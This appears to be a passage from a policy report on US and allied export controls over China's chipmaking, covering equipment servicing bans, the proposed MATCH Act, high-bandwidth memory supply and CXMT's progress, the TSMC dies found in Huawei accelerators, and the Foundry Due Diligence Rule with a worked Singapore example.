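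A ban on new tools stops a fab from growing, but withdrawing parts and repairs reduces the number of chips it can make with the machines it already has. If 15% of those machines broke down for good each year, only 61% would still work after three years.

Yield could fall faster. In a process with 500 steps, if each step spoils one chip in 10,000, about 95% of chips are usable. If badly maintained machines raise the rate to one in 1,000, the usable share drops to about 61%. Rhodium Group describes ending service and repair as a core American priority in talks with allies, on the expectation that Chinese yields would drop to critically low levels.

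Fujian Jinhua is the clearest case of such a withdrawal. This state-backed company was preparing to mass-produce DRAM, the working memory in computers, when the United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018. The American company Micron had accused it of using stolen technology. American toolmakers' engineers left within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese company developing the manufacturing process with it, suspended its work. Within months the new factory, which had cost billions of dollars, was at a standstill.

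The company survived. It settled with Micron in 2023, and an American judge acquitted it of criminal charges in February 2024. By 2024 it had increased production of DDR4, an older type of DRAM, while still under sanctions, according to a trade report cited by CSIS. The withdrawal therefore delayed the company by several years, during which the memory market moved on to newer products.

SMIC would be harder to stop than Fujian Jinhua, which lost its process partner as well as its service engineers and had little production experience of its own. SMIC has run advanced fabs for years and has had time to prepare. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs already keep older ASML machines running with independent engineers and grey-market parts. The fabs have also stockpiled spares and can take more from machines they haven't installed.

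Ending service would also deprive BIS of one of its few ways to see whether a tool sold for 28 nm chips has moved to a 7 nm line, because engineers would no longer visit the fab. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint and panopticon effects conflict here, since cutting off a customer also means losing a way to monitor it.

### Components for Chinese tools

Chinese toolmakers rely on foreign suppliers for some of the parts that are hardest to make. An etcher needs a radio-frequency generator to power the plasma, a matching network to deliver that power efficiently, and an electrostatic chuck to hold the wafer flat by electric charge. Controls on these components can delay Chinese replacements for foreign tools, and so lengthen the time it takes to circumvent controls on several layers of the supply chain.

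The 2024 listings restricted American components, but allied governments had no comparable controls at the time. Rhodium Group expected the loss of American suppliers alone to have little effect, since Chinese toolmakers had spent years stockpiling parts and finding other sources. Components are smaller than whole machines, and many have ordinary uses in other industries. A control on components would need agreement among more governments and would probably be evaded more often than a control on finished tools.

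### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would extend American controls in all these directions. The bill, introduced on 2 April, covers any tool or component that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's, which is close to a legal definition of a chokepoint. China is one of these countries, so a tool could in principle fall outside the definition once a Chinese company matched it, though the bill fixes the comparison at the date it becomes law. The bill also names specific tools, including all immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures.

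American officials would first ask allies to adopt the same controls. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports, for example by restricting the use of American components in its tools. This could be effective with ASML because the company makes the light sources for its scanners in San Diego.

Later in April, the bill's sponsor offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

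| Provision | Bill as introduced | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, through an earlier law, if already restricted in January 2026 |
| Other Chinese companies covered | Advanced fabs and all toolmakers | Advanced fabs and all toolmakers |
| Licences for tools | Denied | Presumed denied |
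| Servicing at covered sites, in person or remote | Licence required, and denied | Licence required, with no denial policy in the main provision |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

Both versions would expire after five years and exempt existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run. The substitute is less strict about servicing, but officials would still have to certify each year that servicing applications are held to the same standard as tool applications. It also calls for a review of components such as electrostatic chucks and radio-frequency generators.

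The time allowed for allies also lets Chinese chipmakers stockpile tools. At the 2024 rate, they would buy about $16 billion worth in 150 days and $31 billion worth in 300.

In early December 2026, it was unclear whether the MATCH Act would pass. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on 5 December that members of Congress were trying to include it, with its 150-day period, in the annual defence bill. Two days earlier, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, IO+, 2026). The Dutch government was lobbying against the act.

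### Verdict on new tools

New etching and deposition tools are a weakening chokepoint. Chinese companies already supply over 40% of the Chinese market, and their tools are probably adequate or close to it at older nodes. If the overall localisation rate kept rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it would pass 75% in 2030, though the remaining foreign tools will be the hardest to replace. Advanced inspection tools and etchers for the most demanding work should remain chokepoints for longer, perhaps into the 2030s.

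Export controls are harder to enforce on these tools than on scanners, because fabs use far more of them, from more suppliers, and most of the machines can make both older and newer types of chip. Many have reached banned buyers through shell companies and false statements about their use. A countrywide ban by all the supplying governments would be easier to enforce than the present rules, but it would cut off fabs that make ordinary chips. Khan's 2021 judgement that China was closest to making these tools itself has held up well.

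### Verdict on servicing

Restricting servicing is the fastest control on chipmaking available to the United States and its allies, and the only one in this layer that could reduce China's current output. Only the original maker fully understands its machines, so independent engineers are a poor substitute on the newest tools, though a better one on older models. Official service visits are easy to stop because a few large companies employ most of the engineers, but policing spare parts and remote advice is much harder.

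Fujian Jinhua stopped within months and needed up to six years to return to growth. An established fab with a stockpile of parts would probably lose output over one to three years and then recover part of it. A government can surprise its target only once, and most of a year of public debate has already given Chinese fabs time to prepare. A servicing ban would be most effective if the allies imposed it together, at short notice, and only on fabs they already knew were making advanced chips.

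## High-bandwidth memory

Factory tools determine how many processors China can make, but an AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Grunewald and Akula (2026) estimate in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of the world's HBM wafer production. The United States cut China off from most of their HBM in December 2024, and Chinese companies are only beginning to replace it.

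### How a stack is built

HBM stores data in DRAM, like a computer's ordinary working memory, but the maker stacks the pieces of silicon, or dies, on top of one another:

1. The maker produces DRAM dies on a wafer, etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make the through-silicon vias.
2. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the back away until only about 50 micrometres of silicon remain, less than the width of most human hairs.
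3. It cuts the wafer into dies and bonds 8, 12 or more of them into a stack, usually with tiny solder bumps.
4. At the bottom of the stack goes a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor.

A packaging company then joins the finished stack to the processor. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, each carrying 6.4 gigabits a second, which gives 1,024 × 6.4 / 8 = 819 gigabytes a second (GB/s). An ordinary memory module with 64 connections of the same speed delivers 51 GB/s.

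One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, but only 85% of 16-layer stacks do. The thin dies also crack and warp. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that even the leading companies have trouble with 12-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation.

A company must be good at making DRAM before it can make HBM. By 2016, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominated the DRAM industry, with four decades of patents and investment behind them. SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013 and began volume production in 2015, so it has had a decade of practice at stacking memory chips. Despite SK Hynix's lead, another experienced DRAM maker can gain market share within a few years. Micron's share of HBM revenue was 18% in the second quarter of 2026, about double its market share in 2023.

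### Why AI chips need it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. When the chip serves a single user, this sets a speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB, and a chip serving one user must read all of it to produce each token. Nvidia's H100 accelerator reads 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s), so it can produce at most 3,350 / 70 = 48 tokens a second. With memory that delivers 0.4 TB/s, the limit is about 6. A faster processor would not raise either limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H100 can perform 1,979 trillion a second, enough for 14,000 tokens. Serving one user therefore takes only about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

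Operators use more of that capacity by serving many users at once. At each step, the chip reads the weights once and uses them to compute the next token of every user's answer. But it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. If each record is 1 GB, ten users bring the total to 80 GB per step. Each user then gets up to 42 tokens a second, and the chip produces 420 in total instead of 48. With the slower memory, each of the ten users gets 5 tokens a second.

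Batching users raises total output but doesn't make any single answer faster. It also takes up memory, and those ten users would fill the H100's 80 GB. An accelerator therefore needs memory that is large and fast, and HBM is the main way to get both.

### The rule of December 2024

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted processors but left Chinese companies free to buy most HBM, and Huawei bought it mainly from Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted HBM sales to China, as part of a package that also restricted more chipmaking tools. The rule classifies HBM by memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in GB/s divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold for the countrywide ban.

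For a stack with an area of 110 mm², the threshold is 363 GB/s. A typical stack of HBM2, which dates from 2016, is below it at about 256 GB/s. HBM2E exceeds it, at more than 400 GB/s, as do all later generations. Chinese buyers can still get HBM2, but only directly from the seller and not for AI chips.

The foreign direct product rule extends the ban to SK Hynix and Samsung because both use American tools. It also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A licence exception allows some sales to American and allied-owned companies operating in restricted countries, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

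HBM already packaged with a processor is exempt from the controls on HBM sold separately. The packaged chip falls under the limits on processing power instead, so China can legally buy a weak processor with memory that it could not buy on its own. This leaves a gap if a buyer can remove the memory and reuse it.

BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and required compliance with most of its provisions from 31 December, according to its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). American officials had been signalling the restrictions for nine months by then.

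### The stockpile and later leakage

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the export controls took effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date.

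Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks. If 80% of packaged chips work, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 accelerators. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators of all types in 2025, so the one-month delay was worth most of a year's production.

The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of these, including packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of stacks in 2026.

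China bought most of the stock legally, so it does not count as leakage. Later shipments are harder to measure. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used the packaging exemption to send Samsung's HBM to China attached to very simple chips. Patel and colleagues believed that this trade had stopped by September 2025. But in June 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3, partly through companies in third countries.

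Epoch AI estimated leakage in 2026 at enough HBM for about 80,000 Huawei accelerators, a figure it called highly speculative. It attributed unusually high revenue at two distributors to smuggling and converted the excess revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte. Memory prices have risen steeply since 2025, which could also have raised the distributors' revenue, so the true figure may well be lower. But the method would miss HBM smuggled by any other route, which could make the true figure higher.

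HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). This suggests that the supply from these channels falls far short of demand.

### CXMT's progress

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei, is China's best hope of replacing foreign HBM. It licensed patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German DRAM maker, and hired engineers from foreign companies. By the second quarter of 2026 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of DRAM revenue.

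Its HBM business is much smaller. In October 2025, DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026. In June 2026, CXMT was still struggling to produce 8-layer HBM3 reliably, according to Wang and colleagues, who thought it might skip to HBM3E, an improved version. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

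By late October, CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Reuters' sources said only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026).

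Wang and colleagues estimated a similar yield for 8-layer HBM3, about 25%, by assuming that 35% of the memory dies and 70% of the finished stacks work. If stacking losses are the same for every layer, each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would drop to about 20%. In their model, CXMT loses more memory before stacking than during it, although they call stacking the main obstacle. Controls on the tools that make DRAM may therefore matter more than controls on stacking tools.

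Estimates of Chinese HBM output in 2026 vary widely.

| Source | Date of estimate | HBM stacks | Accelerators they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | About 2 million, CXMT only | 250,000–300,000, with eight stacks each |
| Grunewald and Akula | February 2026 | About 7 million | About 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | About 1 million in finished Huawei chips | 240,000, with four stacks each |

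Timing explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use nearly 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. If each wafer holds about 550 dies and the overall yield is 25%, a wafer produces about 17 eight-layer stacks. CXMT's annualized output would then rise from 1 million stacks to 6 million during 2026.

The estimate of 7 million is therefore close to the rate CXMT might reach at the end of 2026, but too high for the year as a whole. Epoch AI also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. Its timing assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's output by three quarters. Since CXMT was still preparing for limited HBM3E production in October, the two lower estimates look more realistic.

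CXMT also has a financial reason to go slowly on HBM. Its operating margin was about 70% in early 2026, nearly all from ordinary memory, which was in short supply worldwide. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a better margin. CXMT's plans for the money from its stock market listing don't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect it to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, because they assume the government will press it to do so.

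### Huawei's own memory

In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950PR accelerator would use HBM developed in-house, with bandwidth of up to 1.6 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI doubts that this is HBM in the usual sense, because the memory sits too far from the processor in a photograph said to show the chip, and because the bandwidth is half that of the older 910C. The memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper type used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

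A second model, the 950DT, uses faster memory that delivers 4 TB/s. Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026 but has not named the memory's manufacturer. CXMT is the most likely supplier. YMTC's subsidiary XMC is also developing HBM, but Epoch AI assumes it makes a tenth as much as CXMT. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make up for some of their disadvantage in bandwidth with a custom design that departs from the industry standard.

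### The tools that Chinese HBM still needs

CXMT makes its memory with ASML's immersion scanners and with American and Japanese etching and deposition tools. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List when it expanded the list in December 2024. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. They cite an analysis that found CXMT probably had enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

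American controls cover only some of the tools for stacking, as Epoch AI's survey of them shows.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Disco, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Cutting out the dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
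| Attaching wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials, EV Group | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper without solder, and future generations of HBM will probably need it. Grunewald and Akula want to restrict hybrid bonding tools before Chinese companies become less dependent on them. The United States already restricts the advanced bonding machines that the South Korean company Hanmi makes for current generations. But Patel and colleagues think CXMT can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost.

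Naura and two smaller Chinese companies are also developing assembly tools for HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. CXMT does not have to do the stacking itself, since Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for it. Restrictions on CXMT alone would not cover these companies.

### Designing around the shortage

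Huawei's main workaround is to use different chips for processing a prompt and writing the answer. In the first stage, called prefill, the model handles many tokens of the prompt together, so one reading of the weights serves all of them and slow memory matters less. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. The 950DT has the same processor but faster memory, which suits it to writing the answer. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026, about half of all the accelerators Epoch AI expects it to make that year.

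If the 950PR had to generate answers with the 70 GB model, a single user would get at most 23 tokens a second, compared with 57 on the 950DT. Patel and colleagues consider cheaper memory unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale. Huawei avoids the worst of this slowdown by splitting the work between the two chips, but it still needs enough HBM for the second stage.

Designers can also spread a model over more chips. Four 950PRs can each read a quarter of the weights at the same time, which raises the limit from 23 to 91 tokens a second. The real speed is lower because the chips have to exchange results for every token.

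Huawei already connects 384 accelerators in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system, and plans another with 8,192. At that size, Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Larger systems also use more power and have more optical links and switches that can fail. Their performance depends heavily on software, where Huawei is weak. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

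Large clusters make better use of slow memory, but every extra accelerator needs its own memory. Large clusters therefore cannot make up for a shortage of HBM unless the added chips use another type of memory.

### Verdict on the four measures

HBM is very hard to replace. Three companies control 97% of supply. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the price formula gives a 33-fold rise in the buyer's effective price if all three withdraw. Switching to cheaper types of memory would reduce the real damage for prefill, when the model processes the prompt, but much less for generating answers.

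Enforcement is easy while the memory is still with its manufacturers, because regulators need to watch only three companies and a large order from an unknown buyer stands out. It becomes difficult once the memory reaches a distributor, because a 24 GB stack is the size of a fingernail and costs about $360 at Epoch AI's assumed price. The control also depends on South Korea, where two of the three companies are based.

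Leakage is probably modest compared with demand but large compared with Chinese production. According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggled HBM supplies a third as many Huawei accelerators in 2026 as Chinese-made HBM does. The stockpile weakened the control far more than smuggling has since.

The time to circumvention for HBM3-class memory will probably be about four years. If CXMT expands as Wang and colleagues expect and its yield stays at 25%, it could make around 13 million stacks in 2028, as many as the entire foreign stockpile. A higher yield would bring that date forward. Matching the newest foreign memory will take longer, since Samsung was already expanding its HBM4 sales in July 2026.

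As of December 2026, HBM is still the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every processor that China's advanced fabs could produce, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Memory would run out first even if they greatly overestimated the fabs' capacity. In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

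Huawei's main constraint will probably shift from memory to processors by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. The controls on lithography and contract chipmaking, which limit Huawei's processors, would then matter more than the control on memory.

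## Contract chipmaking and advanced packaging

In 2020 Huawei could design a competitive AI processor but, like Nvidia and AMD, relied on TSMC to make it. A government that can direct the foundry can therefore stop such a company's most advanced products with a single order, as the United States did to Huawei that year. Huawei got around the order because SMIC learned to make its chips and TSMC unknowingly kept making some of them, ordered by another customer.

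### Why a designer cannot simply move

A chip's layout follows the geometric rules of one foundry's process. Moving it from TSMC to Samsung usually takes a year or more, because the designer has to repeat most of the work after synthesis and pay for new masks. At the most advanced nodes, the only choices are TSMC, Samsung and Intel. All three depend on American tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers whatever they make.

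The foreign direct product rule matters because the countries with the factories may have nothing like it. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) found that American allies can generally restrict advanced chips in some way but often have no equivalent of that rule or the Entity List. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list only in June 2025, nearly five years after American rules made TSMC stop supplying Huawei.

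A foundry knows which process a customer uses, how many wafers it orders and where they go, but may not know who controls the customer or is ordering through it.

### How Huawei lost TSMC

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC kept supplying it because TSMC's chips were made abroad and contained too little American technology to exceed the 25% de minimis limit. BIS closed this gap in two steps. On 15 May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software, and allowed 120 days for orders already in production. On 17 August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy a standard phone processor from MediaTek of Taiwan instead. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May and stopped shipping in mid-September.

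Huawei used the time to stockpile. Its total inventories had already grown by about three-quarters during 2019, to 167 billion yuan ($24 billion), and in the summer of 2020 it rushed to get as many finished processors out of Taiwan as it could. In September 2020 its then chairman, Guo Ping, said that it had enough chips for base stations and other business equipment but was still looking for a solution for phones, which used hundreds of millions of chips a year. A stockpile lasts longest for products that sell in small numbers, and AI accelerators are closer to base stations than to phones in sales volume.

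Huawei was briefly the world's largest phone seller, in the second quarter of 2020, but its phone business then collapsed. Its consumer division's revenue fell from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021, partly because Huawei had sold Honor. The rest of the phone business survived because American licences let Qualcomm sell Huawei processors that worked on 4G networks but not 5G.

Huawei returned in September 2023, three years after TSMC's last shipment, with the Mate 60 Pro and its 7 nm processor from SMIC. The chip was a manufacturing generation behind the 5 nm processor TSMC had made for Huawei's 2020 phones, but buyers in China still wanted the phone. The consumer division's revenue recovered to 339 billion yuan in 2024, about 70% of its 2020 level.

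Huawei has also tried to avoid depending on a single foundry again. CSIS describes a group of chip factories linked to Huawei, some of which operated with few or no restrictions because they appeared to be independent. BIS had listed one of them, PXW, but did not list SwaySure, PXT or Qingdao Si'En until December 2024.

### The dies made for Sophgo

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes machines for mining cryptocurrency. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

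Estimates of the number of dies range from more than 2 million to about 2.9 million, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China also put the number in the millions. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so if 80% of packaged chips work, the dies were enough for 800,000 to 1.16 million accelerators, or between one and one and a half years of Huawei's total output at the 2025 rate. Chinese companies had also obtained a stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks, enough for all 2.9 million dies, which need 11.6 million stacks at four per die.

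The order was small for TSMC. If each wafer yielded 40 good dies, 2.9 million dies took about 72,500 wafers, less than half a percent of the 16 million or more that TSMC can process in a year. The volume would not have stood out, but the design might have, because it is unusual for a company with Sophgo's background to order so many large dies with connections for HBM.

BIS had warned foundries about such cases in October 2023, when it told them to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It had also put 13 Chinese organisations involved in AI chips on the Entity List. But a listed company could still order through someone else, and a foundry that was suspicious could still accept the customer's explanation.

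In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7 nm and below for Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List; 14 of the 16 were in China and two in Singapore. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Since the maximum penalty is usually twice the value of the goods, that figure implies sales of about $500 million.

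### Joining the processor to its memory

A die from TSMC needs a connection to memory before it can work as an accelerator. Each HBM stack has 1,024 connections, so a processor with eight stacks needs more than 8,000 wires across a few millimetres. Because the wires on an ordinary chip carrier are too wide for that, packaging companies put an interposer between the dies and the carrier. The interposer is a thin slab, often of silicon, with much finer wiring.

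TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The name gives the order of the steps:

1. TSMC makes interposers on a silicon wafer, with wiring on the surface and vertical copper connections through the silicon.
2. It places the processor dies and memory stacks on the interposers and joins them with thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. It cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate, the larger carrier that connects it to the circuit board.

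Newer versions replace the full interposer with small silicon bridges under the edges of the dies, because very large interposers are expensive and tend to warp.

Packaging mistakes are costly. A package with two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs ten attachments. If each succeeds 98% of the time, only 82% of packages work, and a failed package can waste eight good memory stacks. Huawei is short of HBM, so losing those stacks matters more to it than the cost of packaging.

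Samsung and Intel have their own advanced packaging methods, and ASE and Amkor do part of the packaging work. Capacity is scarce even for favoured customers. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD and Nvidia have both invested in expanding supply, prioritising substrates, packaging and testing.

Chinese companies are much closer to the frontier in advanced packaging than in lithography, mainly because the features are larger. The finest wires on a typical silicon interposer are about 400 nm wide, ten times the narrowest width an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. Old scanners can print these wires, and Chinese companies already make scanners for packaging. The remaining problems are flatness, heat and accurate placement, which a company can work on without an EUV machine.

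China also started earlier. Packaging once depended on cheap labour, so foreign chip companies moved much of it to Asia. Chinese companies bought foreign packaging businesses before governments worried about such purchases. JCET bought STATS ChipPAC of Singapore in 2015, and Tongfu took control of two AMD packaging plants in 2016. By TrendForce's count, the Chinese companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian earned about a quarter of the combined revenue of the world's ten largest packaging companies in 2024. Most of their packaging work is simpler than CoWoS. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, specialises in more advanced packaging and has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

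### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The Sophgo case showed that a foundry could obey the rules as it understood them and still supply Huawei. In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip, unless they can rebut that presumption in one of three ways. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the rule is meant to get chips classified correctly and to give the government direct oversight of designers and packagers.

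The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it no longer trusted customers' own figures because a foundry cannot readily tell from a design file how fast the finished chip will be, and contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor limit and have another company combine several in one package. BIS therefore chose two facts that are harder to misstate: the node, which the foundry knows, and the number of dies in the chip, which whoever packages it knows.

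The first route depends on the designer's identity. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. A company can apply to join them unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A second group, authorised designers, could use the same route without prior approval. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese location or parent, and be willing to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter with a questionnaire covering, for example, whether the buyer seems to be overpaying or a freight company is listed as the final destination.

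The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorised status to be temporary. In April 2026 it moved the deadline for applying for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026 (BIS, 2026). After the new deadline, an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days.

The other two routes depend on the transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packagers does so. The company that packages it must attest that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

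Nobody counts the transistors. The rule uses an approximation:

approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

A package's transistor count is the sum of its dies' counts. TSMC's N6 process fits 107.7 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at 279 mm². At about 138 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, it reaches 30 billion at 218 mm². Leaving part of the die empty doesn't lower the count, because the formula uses the density that the process allows. The dies in the Ascend 910B, at around 650 mm², would be far over the 30 billion limit.

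Transistor count is still a rough guide to performance. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. A chip that used its transistors equally well would reach the 4,800 threshold with 24 billion, so the old warning sign at 50 billion was much too high, and even a limit of 30 billion could miss some chips above the threshold. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the new limits is an advanced AI chip. If a chip passes the test and nothing else looks wrong, the foundry can rely on the customer's performance figures, but passing does not make a restricted chip legal.

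### The doubt of 2025 and the change of November 2026

BIS had written the new presumption to depend on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule. If a chip needed no licence for its destination, a foundry might conclude that the presumption no longer mattered. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned BIS that it was now unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. He asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in force.

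BIS settled the matter in its rule of 19 November 2026, which is mainly about remote access to data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored earlier licence requirements for many countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. It also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

At the same time, BIS closed the two transistor-count routes to any designer that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in one of those five countries or a listed country of concern (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Only approved or authorised status remains open to these designers. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into pieces below the transistor limit, and ordering them from a South Korean or Taiwanese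 foundry.

The change also affects honest companies. 이 notes that the main users of the closed routes were small and medium-sized designers without approved status, and that six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean. Those packagers can still handle the chips, but their assurance no longer overcomes the presumption for designers in the affected countries.

### An order from Singapore

Suppose an independent company in Singapore designs a chip for security cameras. It is not an approved designer. It orders the chip on TSMC's N6 process, has ASE package it in Taiwan, and wants delivery in Singapore. The chip has a 180 mm² die and no HBM, and it performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 100 × 8 = 800, far below 4,800.

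N6 is more advanced than 16 nm, so TSMC must presume that this camera chip is meant for a data centre. TSMC's customer cannot be an authorised designer, because Singapore is not one of the qualifying countries. The chip has about 180 × 107.7 million, or 19.4 billion, transistors. ASE is on the approved list, so under the 2025 rule its attestation to that count would overcome the presumption. TSMC could then accept the stated TPP and ship without a licence.

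Since 19 November 2026, TSMC has had to treat the chip as restricted even with ASE's attestation, and restricted chips now need a licence for Singapore. The designer can apply for approved status, request a licence for the order, or redesign the chip for a node older than 16 nm. Any of these could make a small company miss a product season.

Small changes to the order give different results.

| Designer and package | Under the 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
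|---|---|---|
| Singapore company, one die (19.4 billion transistors) | ASE's attestation is enough | Approved status or a licence |
| Singapore company, two dies in one package (38.8 billion) | Approved status or a licence | Approved status or a licence |
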